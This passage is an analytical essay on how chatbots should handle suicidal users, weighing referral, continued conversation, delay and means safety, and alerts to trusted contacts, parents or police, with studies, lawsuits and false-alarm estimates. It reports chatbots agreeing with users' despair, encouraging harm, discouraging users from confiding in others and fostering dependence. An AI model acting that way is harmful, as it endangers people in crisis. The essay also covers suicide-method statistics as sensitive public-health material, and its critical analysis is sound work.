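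Chatbots often fail to ask what keeps a suicidal user from getting help. Nepal and colleagues ran scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in which a suicidal user kept declining outside help. The chatbots that stopped recommending outside help sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. Of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to get help, only 2% included a question about what was stopping them. The scripted user never explained the refusal without being asked, though a real user might. Still, a chatbot that stays in the conversation without asking about the obstacle isn't doing what Whiteside or Ajmani and colleagues propose.

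The second risk is that the chatbot will agree with the user's despair. Developers train chatbots partly on what people like to hear, so chatbots tend to agree too readily. This tendency, called sycophancy, is especially dangerous when someone says they are worthless or that nothing will change. In the survey, 73.8% of participants had encountered sycophancy, and it had a stronger link with bad outcomes than any other behavior the survey covered.

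Varadarajan and colleagues asked about three other harmful behaviors: encouraging or normalizing something harmful, discouraging the person from talking to others, and reinforcing an ungrounded belief. Overall, 54% of respondents had experienced at least one, including 44.1% of those without active suicidal thoughts in the past year and 66.7% of those with them. Among the 21 people who had spent time in a psychiatric hospital that year, 90.5% had experienced at least one. People who had been suicidal reported about as much benefit from AI as the others, but more harm and more reliance on it.

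These are users' own descriptions of up to a year of conversations, and very distressed people may get or provoke different replies, or remember them differently. The pattern is still a serious problem for this position, because the people who most need an AI to stay with them until they reach a human report the worst experiences with it. However, exposure to harmful behavior wasn't linked to how often people used AI for support, so using it less often might not be enough protection.

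Safeguards may also weaken as a conversation goes on. Common Sense Media's tests of teenage accounts suggested this, and Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told NPR that people had seen safety guardrails fail. A model that talks with someone for an hour until their sister wakes up has many more chances to make a mistake than one that sends a single reply.

Companies also have a commercial reason to favor staying in the conversation. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which followed 18 Americans using general-purpose models for emotional support, argues that people now rely on these systems as a form of care while the main design incentives reward engagement. A company could describe a product that keeps lonely people talking as a bridge to human help, whether or not its users ever reach a person.

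Some critics reject the position for these reasons. Allen Frances, the psychiatrist who interviewed Whiteside, has argued that suicidal patients should not use chatbots at all, because their tendency to validate what users say can strengthen self-destructive thoughts.

### Deaths and lawsuits

The 29-year-old woman in NPR's report had talked for months to a ChatGPT persona she treated as her therapist. The record her family shared with NPR is nearly 1,800 pages long. ChatGPT recommended 988, but nobody knows whether she contacted it. Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes the chatbot kept her from opening up to other people.

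That may be right, but one case can't establish it. Freedenthal cites a study in which only 45% of people who died by suicide had let anyone know, directly or indirectly, that they were thinking about it. People often kept such thoughts to themselves before chatbots existed, and this woman might have told nobody even without one. Her case does show that a referral made during a very long conversation can fail to put someone in touch with a human.

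By December 2025, eight other families had sued OpenAI over a relative's suicide or mental health crisis, according to Speaking of Suicide. A year later, The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported 33 coordinated lawsuits against the company, not all of which involve a death. The father of a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon filed one of them. He told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*) that conversations with ChatGPT had led his son to believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer.

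State governments are also suing OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The eight states accuse OpenAI of claiming without basis that its products were safe. They cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company set out to make users dependent.

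These are all allegations, and no court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT caused any of the deaths. The coordinated cases were still under way at the start of December 2026. OpenAI told NPR that it trains ChatGPT to recognize warning signs, including ones that emerge over time, to refuse requests for harmful information, and to encourage people to contact a professional or someone they trust.

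Death counts can't establish cause either. Freedenthal found 11 suicides publicly linked to chatbots between March 2023 and December 2025, and stresses that "linked to" does not mean "caused by". About 720,000 people die by suicide worldwide each year, or roughly 9 in every 100,000. At that rate, about 70,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot had no effect. The fact that someone who died by suicide had used ChatGPT is therefore very little evidence that the chatbot contributed. The 11 known cases are also a poor measure of harm, because most families never see the conversations. Transcripts are much better evidence than either number, since they can show whether the chatbot encouraged someone, agreed with their despair or discouraged them from telling others.

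### The limits defenders propose

Defenders of staying mostly answer these objections by limiting what the conversation is for. Whiteside wants chatbots to remind users repeatedly that they are machines. If a user asks a chatbot to act as a therapist, it would decline and turn the conversation to people in the user's life they might talk to. She also wants chatbots never to encourage harm or romanticize suicide. Varadarajan and colleagues add that chatbots should not promise to be there forever or to keep everything confidential. In their survey, promises of confidentiality, therapist-like behavior and encouragement to keep talking had the strongest links with reliance.

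Ajmani and colleagues also want chatbots to detect dependence across conversations. Signs might include repeated crisis disclosures or long-term avoidance of people, and the chatbot would respond by nudging the user toward other support. This requires some memory of earlier crises, and a bridge conversation already involves more personal details than a refusal does. The researchers therefore call for strict limits on what data companies keep and a ban on training models on these conversations.

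None of these writers sets a maximum number of minutes or messages for the conversation. The ten minutes in Whiteside's advice are meant to make the crisis manageable, not to set a deadline. A fixed limit could simply delay the hard stop, cutting the user off at the worst moment. A limit tied to progress seems more workable. If the user is no closer to contacting anyone after several messages, the chatbot should say so and ask what is stopping them, instead of continuing to offer comfort.

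Some users will still refuse to contact anyone. Kaveladze and colleagues would let the conversation continue when the user sees it as the best help available, though they intend this for adults and older adolescents and want stricter safeguards for younger children. Freedenthal suggests that AI companies hire permanent teams of mental health professionals who could take over when someone intends to act soon, so that the user would not have to find a person at one in the morning.

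## The case for helping the person delay

A referral or a long conversation can fail because the person acts before anyone answers. Supporters of the third position therefore focus on time. If the worst of a crisis usually passes within hours, the chatbot's most important task is to help the user get through those hours without acting. It doesn't have to resolve why they want to die, or even make them feel much better. *Controlling Access to Suicide Means* states the underlying assumption that an obstacle can often delay an attempt until the period of high risk has passed.

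The two ways to gain time are means safety, which makes it harder to act, and short coping steps, which help the person wait. Means safety has far more evidence, but most of it comes from laws and engineering, not from conversations.

### When a method becomes harder to reach

From the 1950s, many countries made household gas much less poisonous. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 62 studies of this and other restrictions on poisons. Suicides by domestic gas fell in all 13 countries where a change could be calculated, but total suicides did not always fall. The table gives deaths per 100,000 people. The last column is the change in total suicides minus the change in gas suicides.

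| Place and years | By domestic gas | By all methods | Change in other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, 1962–63 to 1970–71 | 10.4 to 1.75 | 24.15 to 16.15 | +0.65 |
| Scotland, 1962 to 1975 | 4.21 to 0.21 | 9.10 to 8.16 | +3.06 |
| Switzerland, 1954 to 1965 | 3.6 to 1.72 | 22.61 to 18.56 | −2.17 |
| West Germany, 1963 to 1976 | 2.24 to 0.07 | 19.4 to 21.7 | +4.47 |
| Netherlands, 1962 to 1973 | 1.40 to 0.04 | 6.56 to 8.62 | +3.42 |

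In England and Wales, total suicides fell almost as much as gas suicides did, although a ten-year comparison in the same review found that suicides by other methods rose 28% there. In Scotland, a rise in other methods offset about three-quarters of the fall in gas suicides. In West Germany and the Netherlands, suicides by other methods rose by more than gas suicides fell. Even if everyone who would have used gas had switched, that could not explain the whole rise, so something else was pushing suicide rates up. One country's totals can therefore overstate or understate how many suicides were prevented.

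The evidence on pesticides is clearer. Sri Lanka banned several of the most dangerous products between 2008 and 2011. From 2011 to 2015, pesticide suicides fell from 8.5 to 4.2 per 100,000 people, and the overall suicide rate fell by almost as much, from 18.3 to 14.3. *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012* found that some people switched to other methods after pesticide restrictions, but far too few to cancel the benefit. In India, by contrast, pesticide suicides fell by 48% between 2001 and 2014, but the overall rate probably stayed level or rose.

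Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, summarized 20 reviews covering 179 studies. In a recent review that they rated highly, overall suicide rates fell by 7% to 45% after pesticide bans. They rated 12 of the 20 reviews as critically low in quality, and the reviews of bridge barriers repeatedly drew on the same few sites.

Barriers on bridges greatly reduce suicides at those sites. The best review in that overview pooled 12 studies and found about 91% fewer suicides there, with a plausible range of 73% to 97%. Some people go elsewhere instead. *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States* (2025) cites an analysis in which deaths fell by 86% at the protected sites and rose by 44% at similar sites nearby. Deaths by this method still fell by 28% across the cities.

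The newest results come from an American bridge where workers finished installing nets in January 2024. BMJ Group's *Findings highlight the importance of barriers to prevent suicides by jumping* reports that suicides there fell 73% over the next year, from 2.48 a month to 0.67. John Branch of The New York Times reported in January 2026 that the bridge had averaged about 30 suicides a year for decades, then had eight in 2024 and four in 2025. Staff stepped in to help someone 94 times in 2025, so people in crisis were still going there. Neither source measures how many died elsewhere.

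It can take years to learn whether a barrier prevents suicides or shifts them to other places. When Sinyor and Levitt first studied a barrier in Toronto, deaths at the bridge had dropped from about nine a year to none, but deaths at other bridges had risen and the city's total for this method had not changed. Sinyor, Schaffer and Redelmeier (2017) revisited the question with 11 years of data in *Did the suicide barrier work after all?* The City of Toronto's *Suicide Prevention Through Bridge Modification* reports that by then the rise at other bridges was gone and suicides by all methods had declined across the city. That citywide decline could have many causes.

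An obstacle also has to actually impede the person. *Effectiveness of partial restriction of access to means in jumping suicide* (2024) examined four bridges with incomplete barriers. Deaths fell significantly at two and did not change significantly at the other two.

### Whether people change their method

Method substitution is a shift from a restricted suicide method to another one. If substitution were complete, means safety would change how people die but not how many die. Lim and colleagues tested for substitution across 29 restrictions by comparing changes in suicides by the restricted method with changes in suicides by all other methods. Under complete substitution, the line relating the two would have a slope of −1. They found a slope of −0.06, with a plausible range of −0.25 to 0.14, and concluded that the changes in other methods were coincidental.

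The test is weaker than it looks. The study's line predicts the change in suicides by the restricted method from the change in suicides by other methods, which rise and fall for many unrelated reasons, and this makes the slope flatter. The middle half of the changes spans 1.57 deaths per 100,000 for the restricted methods and 3.87 for the others. Squaring the ratio of these spans suggests that even complete substitution would have produced a slope of only about −0.16, which is inside the study's range. The medians are stronger evidence against substitution. Deaths by the restricted method fell by a median of 1.18 per 100,000. Complete substitution would have raised deaths by other methods by about as much, but they fell by a median of 0.09.

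Waiting periods for buying a gun are the closest thing to a test of delay alone, because the buyer can still get the gun a few days later. Hadah, in a discussion paper from May 2026, estimates that they reduce gun suicides by 12%, with no sign that people switch to other methods, and that repealing them increases gun suicides. ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* summarizes a 2025 study by Arnold and Priestley, which estimates a reduction of 5% in gun suicides and 2% in all suicides. Guns account for a little over half of American suicides, so a 5% fall with no switching would lower the total by nearly 3%. The estimate of 2% could be lower because a few people switched methods, or just because of rounding. A 2023 review by the research organization RAND found moderate evidence that waiting periods prevent gun suicides but only limited evidence that they affect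 total suicides.

*Extreme Risk Protection Orders and Firearm and Nonfirearm Suicides in the US* (Brown, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) studied laws that let courts temporarily remove guns from people at high risk, and found no measurable switch to other suicide methods in the first year. But the paper also estimates that the laws prevented 3.79 gun suicides per 100,000 people, in counties where the average rate was only 2.1. The size of that effect can't be right, so the study deserves less weight.

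In *Stability in the choice of method*, Deisenhammer, Kuen and colleagues asked 130 patients, shortly after a suicide attempt, about their thinking during the crisis, which population figures can't show. During the whole crisis, 63.1% had considered only one method, and 26.9% used a different method from the one they first had in mind. People whose crisis lasted an hour or less were more likely to have stayed with one method. This is encouraging because a short delay matters most in those crises.

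The study covers only people who made an attempt, so it leaves out anyone who met an obstacle and gave up. It also doesn't show that an obstacle protects someone permanently. Of the patients with more than one attempt, fewer than half had used the same method each time.

The larger difficulty for a chatbot is that it needs the user's consent. A net or a ban protects people whether or not they agree to it, including those who never mention their thoughts to anyone. A chatbot can only ask the user to put up a barrier, at a moment when part of them may not want one. The population evidence therefore supports putting distance between a person and danger much more strongly than it supports asking the person to do it.

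### The safety plan

Safety plans do rely on asking. The best-known version, by the psychologists Barbara Stanley and Gregory Brown, has six steps, and a clinician and a patient write it together. Both *The Zero Suicide Model* and *Computer Administered Safety Planning for Individuals at Risk for Suicide* (2017) list the steps. The right-hand column below shows what the user in the invented exchange might write.

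| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. Warning signs | Awake after midnight, going over the same thoughts |
| 2. Things to do alone | A shower, slow breathing, a familiar podcast |
| 3. People and places that distract | The kitchen instead of the bedroom; a friend who likes to talk about football |
| 4. People to ask for help | My sister |
| 5. Professionals and crisis services | 988; my doctor |
| 6. Safer surroundings | My sister keeps anything dangerous at her place |

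The person uses the first step to recognize when to take out the plan. They then work down the list, moving on if a step doesn't help. At the third step they can have company without mentioning suicide, which is easier for someone who fears being a burden. At the fourth they tell someone about the crisis. The sixth step works best if they have already done it on a calmer day. In a crisis with no plan, the sixth step should come first, because the other steps all take time.

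A crisis response plan is a similar list on a small card. *Content Analysis of Warning Signs Identified as Part of Crisis Response Planning* describes a research project in which trained staff took 20 to 60 minutes to make each plan. They began by asking the person to tell the story of a recent crisis.

Both kinds of plan have largely replaced the no-suicide contract, in which a patient promised not to attempt suicide. *One Size Does Not Fit All* explains that a plan instead covers what the patient will do when a crisis comes. *Safety Planning*, a paper on discharge from psychiatric hospitals, found no evidence that contracts reduce suicidal behavior. Contracts may add to the danger, because patients who fear disappointing their clinician may hide how they feel.

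### What the trials found

In the best-known study, published by Stanley and colleagues in 2018, emergency department staff made safety plans with veterans and then phoned them in the following weeks. Over six months, these patients were about half as likely to show suicidal behavior as patients who received usual care, and more than twice as likely to engage with mental health services. The study was a cohort comparison, as *Exploring the experiences of mental health professionals* correctly describes it, although *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk* calls it a randomized trial. Because patients weren't randomly assigned, the two groups may have differed in other ways.

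A 2017 trial by Bryan and colleagues randomly assigned soldiers at high risk of suicide to crisis response plans or contracts for safety. According to *The Zero Suicide Model*, the plans were better at preventing attempts and reducing suicidal thoughts and hospital stays. If contracts do some harm, though, that harm may explain part of the difference.

Pooled results for adults also favor safety planning. The paper on young people cites an analysis in which it cut suicide attempts and deaths by 43%, with a plausible range of 20% to 59%. The paper also cites a trial across eight emergency departments, where increased screening combined with safety planning led to 43% fewer suicides and suicide-related health care visits. That trial can't show how much of the reduction came from safety planning alone.

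Safety planning has had disappointing results in children and adolescents. *Safety Planning Interventions for Suicide Prevention in Children and Adolescents* (Albaum, Irwin and colleagues, 2025) found five studies of safety planning on its own, in which it did not reduce suicidal thoughts, attempts or return visits. However, five studies with a moderate to high risk of bias can't rule out a benefit. A November 2026 study of adolescents, *Longitudinal trajectories of non-suicidal self-injury, suicidal ideation, and suicide attempts*, linked parents' views of the plan to less self-injury but not to fewer suicidal thoughts.

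For adults, much of the benefit may come from the support provided alongside the plan. *Suicide prevention in primary health care among socially vulnerable populations*, a review from July 2026, concludes that plans seem to work better with follow-up calls and coordinated care than alone. A chatbot that produces a six-step document would be copying the part with the least evidence of working by itself. Digital versions have not supplied that evidence. The 2017 paper on computer-administered plans tested whether people could use the program, not whether it kept them safe.

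These studies also measured suicidal behavior over months, so they don't show that a plan shortens an acute suicidal state. People with a plan might have crises that last just as long but act on them less often, or they might have fewer crises because the phone calls got them into treatment. Staff also usually wrote the plan after the worst had passed, to prepare for the next crisis, which is a different situation from someone writing to a chatbot at the peak of one.

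### How a chatbot could ask for time

At the peak of the crisis, the chatbot would use small pieces of the plan and leave writing the plan for later. Whiteside teaches a short version called "Stop, Drop, and Roll", which she described to Frances. The person first stops anything that adds to the danger, including planning and drinking. They then calm their body with cold water, slow breathing or sleep, and afterward return to other people or a healthy distraction. She says these steps give the person time and reduce the intensity. This is a clinician's judgment, and there is little evidence for each step in the middle of a suicidal crisis.

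In the invented exchange, after giving the crisis line's number, the chatbot could write, "You don't have to decide anything about your life tonight. Could you hold off on doing anything to hurt yourself for the next ten minutes, while we work out who could be with you?" The user answers that ten minutes won't change anything. "Maybe it won't fix what's wrong," the chatbot replies. "But you told me tonight is far worse than usual, and I'd like you to have some time before you do anything that can't be undone."

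The user agrees to wait ten minutes. The chatbot asks whether anything they have thought of using to hurt themselves is nearby, and says a yes or no is enough. The user says yes. The chatbot asks, "Could you leave it where it is and go to another room, or somewhere another person is awake?" Leaving is often better than putting the thing away, because putting it away would mean picking it up. When the user writes again from the kitchen, the chatbot suggests running cold water over their hands and breathing out slowly for a minute, then asks whether they would rather text their sister or call 988 from there.

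Only about one severe state in nine would end within ten minutes, by the dense estimate from Coppersmith and colleagues. But many survivors say they acted within ten minutes of deciding, so a delay that short may still get someone through a dangerous moment, and a user who can't face the whole night may be able to agree to it. After ten minutes, the chatbot should ask again about the urge to act and whether the user is still away from the danger, then suggest a longer delay, ideally until someone is with them. If the user can't agree to even a few minutes, or has already started to act, the chatbot should stop negotiating and direct them to emergency services.

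A plan can wait until the user is steadier. The chatbot could then start it with what just worked, since going to the kitchen and texting their sister already fill two of the six steps.

### Where this could go wrong

Asking about means is risky for a chatbot. Clinicians go into specifics. *Project Safe Guard–Trauma (PSG-T)* describes a trial in which a clinician spends about 20 minutes helping a gun owner write a plan for secure storage. A chatbot that tried to do the same for any danger might list things to remove from the home, which would also be a list of methods. The yes-or-no question avoids this but makes the advice less precise.

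Some users will volunteer details anyway. The chatbot should not comment on how dangerous something is, because telling a user that one thing is less harmful points them toward another. It can again encourage the user to create distance ("I'd like you to be further away from it") without repeating what they named. Whiteside wants chatbots to refuse every request for information about methods. That has to include requests framed as safety questions, such as what to put out of reach.

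A request to wait can also sound dismissive. Someone who has suffered for months may take "hold on until morning" to mean that the chatbot has not understood. The history of no-suicide contracts suggests avoiding "promise me", because the user can fail to keep a promise and then has a reason to hide the failure. It is better to ask them to put off one action for a stated time, and to tell them they don't have to pretend to feel better in the meantime.

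The last objection is that trained people delivered the versions that worked, and the relationship may have been part of the treatment. *The Influence of Treatment Latency on Suicide-Specific Treatment Outcomes* (Probert-Lindström, Bötschi and Gysin-Maillart, 2023) followed 60 patients through a brief therapy after a suicide attempt. Patients who rated their relationship with the therapist more highly had fewer suicidal thoughts later, while how soon the therapy began made no detectable difference. This is a correlation in a small group, but it gives no reason to assume the same words from a chatbot would have the same effect.

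Means safety is the part that depends least on clinical skill. Paul Muller, who campaigned for the nets on the American bridge after losing a relative there, told Branch that ordinary people can do this kind of prevention without much psychiatric training. A chatbot can ask someone to go into another room about as well as a neighbor can. But it can't come over and take the dangerous thing away, and it won't phone the next day, as the emergency department staff did, unless the company has built a way to check in. So before the conversation ends, the chatbot should ask who will contact the user tomorrow and help the user message that person while the user is still willing.

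## The case for alerting someone else

A chatbot can ask who will check on the user tomorrow, but the user still has to contact that person. Supporters of the fourth position think the system should sometimes do it for them, because people who feel like a burden may not reach out. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR that people who are seriously thinking about suicide have come to believe others would be better off without them. If the system waits for a user who believes this to ask for help, others may find out too late.

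Laura Reiley's daughter confided only in ChatGPT. In Hepburn's *After Suicide, Mom Discovers Daughter's ChatGPT Log*, Reiley points out that a human therapist has an ethical and often a legal duty to act when a patient describes a definite plan to kill themselves. She distinguishes this from a patient saying they wish they were dead, which many depressed people do. ChatGPT had no such duty, and at the time it had no way to alert anyone.

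### How Trusted Contact works

OpenAI launched Trusted Contact on May 7, 2026, for adults with personal ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI's announcement and its current help page, OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, describe these steps:

1. The user names one adult in the settings. They have to give that person's email address and can add a phone number.
2. OpenAI invites the person, who has a week to accept. If they decline or don't answer, the user can choose someone else.
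3. Automated systems look for conversations that suggest a serious risk of suicide.
4. When they flag one, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to write to the contact first and suggests how to begin.
5. A small team of trained people reviews the conversation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
6. If the reviewers think the concern is serious, ChatGPT sends the contact a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or in the app.

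The message names the user, says they discussed suicide in a way that may be concerning, and asks the contact to check in. It includes no transcript or details of the conversation. Unless ChatGPT has given the user the warning in step four, no reviewer will see the conversation and no alert will go out. The user can remove the contact at any time, and the contact can withdraw.

Suppose the user in the invented exchange named their sister as their Trusted Contact last spring. When they write at one in the morning that they want to be dead, ChatGPT might flag the message, warn them and keep talking while a reviewer reads it. If the user gave only the sister's email address, she may not see the alert until breakfast. A user who had never set up the feature would get little from it that night, because the sister would first have to wake up and accept an invitation. Texting her directly would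 be quicker. OpenAI says Trusted Contact is not an emergency service and advises people not to rely on it alone.

### Finding the feature

An opt-in feature helps only people who know about it. Rhitu Chatterjee, who reported on Trusted Contact for NPR in September 2026, used ChatGPT but had never seen a prompt to set up the feature. Neither had Chatterjee's editor or several other users. A colleague then opened a new account and saw no mention of it while signing up. When the colleague asked about it in voice mode, ChatGPT suggested that she might be thinking of another app. It did not confirm that the feature existed until Chatterjee corrected it.

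OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact did not yet work in voice mode, which may explain the first answer. Someone who speaks to ChatGPT during a crisis instead of typing therefore lacks this protection. The company reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health, thinks OpenAI should ideally offer the feature to all users before any emergency. OpenAI says only that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone in serious distress who is typing about suicidal thoughts. Ursula Whiteside tried the setup and found the steps simple, but thought they might be harder to follow if she were very upset. She had also run focus groups with members of her organization's peer support groups, who have struggled with suicidal thoughts or survived attempts. They wanted an option like this that they could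 set up while thinking clearly.

Those people already knew how much human contact can help. Lockman expects people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts to be more reluctant to use the feature, but she still sees it as another chance to connect someone with human support. Their reluctance is a problem for the fourth position, which is most needed for people who tell nobody. Reiley's daughter might not have named a contact either.

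### Alerts to parents

Parental alerts, which OpenAI introduced in autumn 2025, depend less on the person in crisis having planned ahead. According to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, a parent and a teenager first link their accounts, and safety notifications are then on by default. If automated systems detect a serious self-harm concern, trained reviewers check for signs of acute distress before anyone contacts the parent. The parent can't read the conversations. Either side can unlink the accounts, but OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does so.

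The alerts also stop when OpenAI identifies the account holder as 18 or older. If it gets the age wrong, a teenager could lose this protection, although OpenAI notifies both the parent and the teenager of the change. The alerts may also fail for more ordinary reasons. In October 2026, some were reported not to have reached parents.

Meta has a similar scheme for its chatbot, Meta AI. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026) announced in July that the company would alert parents who use Instagram's supervision tools if their teenager's conversation with the chatbot suggested a risk of suicide or self-harm. A dedicated AI system looks for these conversations, including ones with only a subtle reference to self-harm, and a person reviews each one before Meta sends an alert. The alerts began in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada.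 Meta already alerted parents whose teenagers repeatedly searched Instagram for terms related to suicide or self-harm, and in October it extended these search alerts to Facebook, according to Bell's *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content* (2026).

### Contacting emergency services

For adults, OpenAI still seems to follow the policy it stated in August 2025 of not referring self-harm cases to the police. In *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026), the company said it notifies law enforcement when there is an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. In the most serious cases of risk to the user, ChatGPT directs them to seek emergency help themselves.

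OpenAI has gone further for teenagers. Its *Introducing parental controls* said the company was working out when to contact emergency services, for example if it detected an imminent threat to life and could not reach a parent. Dexerto's *ChatGPT will now contact police if it detects “imminent harm” from user* quotes a firmer commitment to contact the authorities in that situation.

In July 2026, Meta said it was building a way to contact emergency services when anyone's conversation with Meta AI, including an adult's, suggests an imminent risk of suicide. It already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made more than 19,000 such referrals worldwide in the previous year.

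### How many alerts would be wrong

False alarms matter more for alerts than for OpenAI's count of suicidal users, because each one can reach a friend or relative. Assume again that 1,500 of a million users (0.15%) show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Assume also that the detector flags 95% of those people (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 99% of everyone else (its specificity).

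The detector would correctly flag 1,425 people and miss 75. It would also flag 1% of the other 998,500 users, or 9,985 people. Only about one in eight of the 11,410 people flagged would be showing these signs.

The accuracy figures are invented, but changing them one at a time shows which assumptions matter.

| Assumptions for a million users | Correct flags | False alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
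| 0.15% at risk, 95% sensitivity, 99% specificity | 1,425 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Sensitivity raised to 100% | 1,500 | 9,985 | 13% |
| Specificity raised to 99.9% | 1,425 | 999 | 59% |
| Share at risk raised to 1.5% | 14,250 | 9,850 | 59% |

Catching every real case barely changes the result because there are so few. Reducing false alarms helps far more, but it is hard. The 99% applies to a whole week of use, so if someone sends 50 messages that week and the detector's errors are independent, it can wrongly flag only about one message in 5,000.

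The last row of the table favors opt-in schemes. People who name a trusted contact have probably been suicidal before or worry that they will be, so a flag on one of their accounts is more likely to be right. If a company applied the same detector to every user, a larger share of its flags would be wrong.

Even a correct flag means only that the person was showing signs of planning or intent, not that they would have attempted suicide.

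If a company sent an alert for every flag in the first row, it would needlessly frighten nearly 10,000 friends or relatives a week. Human review can prevent many of these mistakes, because a person may recognize that a user is writing a novel, quoting a song or asking how to help a friend. If reviewers passed on 90% of the correct flags and rejected 90% of the false alarms, the company would send about 1,280 correct alerts and 1,000 false ones. But reviewers would also reject some real cases, raising the number of at-risk people the system missed from 75 to about 220.

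At five minutes per conversation, reviewing 11,410 flags a week would take about 950 hours, or 24 full-time reviewers for every million users covered. Enough of them would have to be on duty at one in the morning. OpenAI aims to complete reviews in under an hour, but that doesn't include the wait until the contact sees the message. A crisis may last one to three hours, so an hour's delay could take up at least a third of it.

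How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what the alert leads to. If one alert in eight is right, sending them all is worthwhile only if a correct alert does more than seven times as much good as a false one does harm. A message from a friend asking how someone is doing could plausibly meet that standard, but a police visit is much less likely to. When alerting parents, OpenAI would rather raise some false alarms than stay silent, and Meta also accepts some errors by sending an alert when a teenager's intent is ambiguous.

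### Whether people would stop confiding

That calculation leaves out what the user does next time. Someone whose family received an alert may never mention suicide to a chatbot again, and others may keep quiet because they have heard about such alerts. Reiley wants chatbots to act when a user has a clear plan, but she told Hepburn that many people use chatbots because their families won't find out and nobody will hospitalize them against their will. This is only her impression, but it fits the Koko trial, where many people said they didn't want anyone to call the police.

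Teenagers may also use code words to avoid detection. Shauna Pomerantz, a professor of child and youth studies at Brock University, suspects they will, though she calls Meta's alerts a step in the right direction (Deschamps, *Meta to alert parents if their child discusses suicide with AI chatbot*, 2026). The chatbot may then fail to recognize the crisis too, and these teenagers would miss the supportive reply and the crisis line's number as well as the alert.

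Advance consent is the best reply to this objection. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Trusted Contact for adults* (Tarre, 2026) quotes Arthur Evans, chief executive of the American Psychological Association, as saying that choosing someone in advance can make it easier to seek help while preserving autonomy. An adult who doesn't want anyone to find out can leave Trusted Contact off. Someone who turns it on gets a warning before each review, so an alert shouldn't come as a complete surprise. The warning may also prompt them to write to the contact themselves.

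The warning comes at a bad moment, though, because a frightened user might stop typing, switch to another chatbot or try to remove the contact. OpenAI could prevent removal by locking the setting during a crisis, but that would put the user's earlier choice above what they want now, which is again open to the autonomy objection. It seems better to let people change their minds, even though some will do so when they most need help.

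Consent is weaker for teenagers. They have to agree to link their accounts, but a parent may insist, and the parent finds out if the teenager unlinks them. OpenAI's help page on parental controls also doesn't mention warning the teenager before an alert. Larry Magid, who runs the online safety nonprofit ConnectSafely and advocated for Meta's alerts, accepts that teenagers have a right to privacy but thinks parents need to know if their child may be at risk. That is reasonable when a life may be in danger, but a company could still tell the teenager first.

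Nobody seems to have published a comparison of what people tell chatbots with and without alerts, so it is unknown how often alerts lead suicidal users to hide their thoughts. If even a tenth did so, a system that reached only a few percent of the rest might do more harm than good.

### Contacts who are unsafe or unprepared

The alert may go to someone who contributed to the crisis. Many of the crises in the survey by Ajmani and colleagues had begun with another person, and a user may have just argued with the partner they named as their contact months ago. Adults can change their contact, and OpenAI advises them to choose someone who will respond with care and to talk to that person beforehand. But it allows only one contact per account, so it has no one else to alert. Lockman also told NPR that a chatbot can't replicate how a trained clinician helps a patient decide whom to choose.

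Teenagers have less choice. Each can link with only one parent or guardian at a time, and for some, the distress comes from home. It might sometimes be safer to alert an aunt or a school counselor first. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was exploring whether teenagers could name a trusted emergency contact with their parents' oversight. Its current help page on parental controls describes no such option, and Trusted Contact is only for adults.

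Even a loving relative may not know what to do. Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026) pointed out that knowing Meta's alerts exist doesn't prepare a parent for the conversation that follows one. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* sensibly suggests asking plainly about suicide, listening before trying to solve anything and agreeing on when to talk again. It warns against making the person feel guilty, for example by telling them how much their death would hurt everyone. OpenAI also tells contacts that they are not responsible for keeping the person safe, although a relative who has just read an alert may find that hard to believe.

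Keeping the alert short protects the user's privacy but makes the contact's job harder. The sister would receive much the same message whether the user had described a definite plan or the reviewers had misread a short story. If the user doesn't answer her call, OpenAI advises her to try another way of reaching them, consider asking someone else to check on them, and call emergency services if she believes the danger is immediate. She has to judge that without knowing what the reviewers read, and even a limited alert can end in a police visit. One remedy would be to let users choose in advance how much an alert may reveal, such as whether they had mentioned a plan for that night.

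### When the police come

Calling emergency services is the hardest form of alert to defend. The user has usually not agreed to it and can't choose who comes. Armed officers at the door can frighten someone who is already in crisis, and the visit may end in a forced hospital stay, with the lasting harms that Cholbi describes. A false alarm can cause all of these harms without any benefit.

Meta's figures don't show how often such visits help, because it reports more than 19,000 referrals but not how many of the people were in danger, received care or came to harm. The referrals average about 365 a week worldwide, compared with the roughly 1.2 million people a week in OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT alone. Posts and private conversations are different, but the comparison suggests that a company would have to be very selective, since emergency services could visit only a tiny fraction of those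 people.

Refusing to call emergency services in any circumstances is also hard to defend. If a user says they have already hurt themselves and then stops replying, a call could save their life, and there may be no time to wait for a friend to read a text. A company could adopt 988's rule for sending help without consent, which requires both imminent danger and a caller who can't or won't work on a safety plan. A trained person, rather than a classifier, would decide whether a case meets the rule. The company would also need to know where the user is, and a chatbot often doesn't have that information. Asking for the user's address when they set up a trusted contact might therefore improve emergency response more than a better detector would.

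## What models do now when a user discloses a crisis

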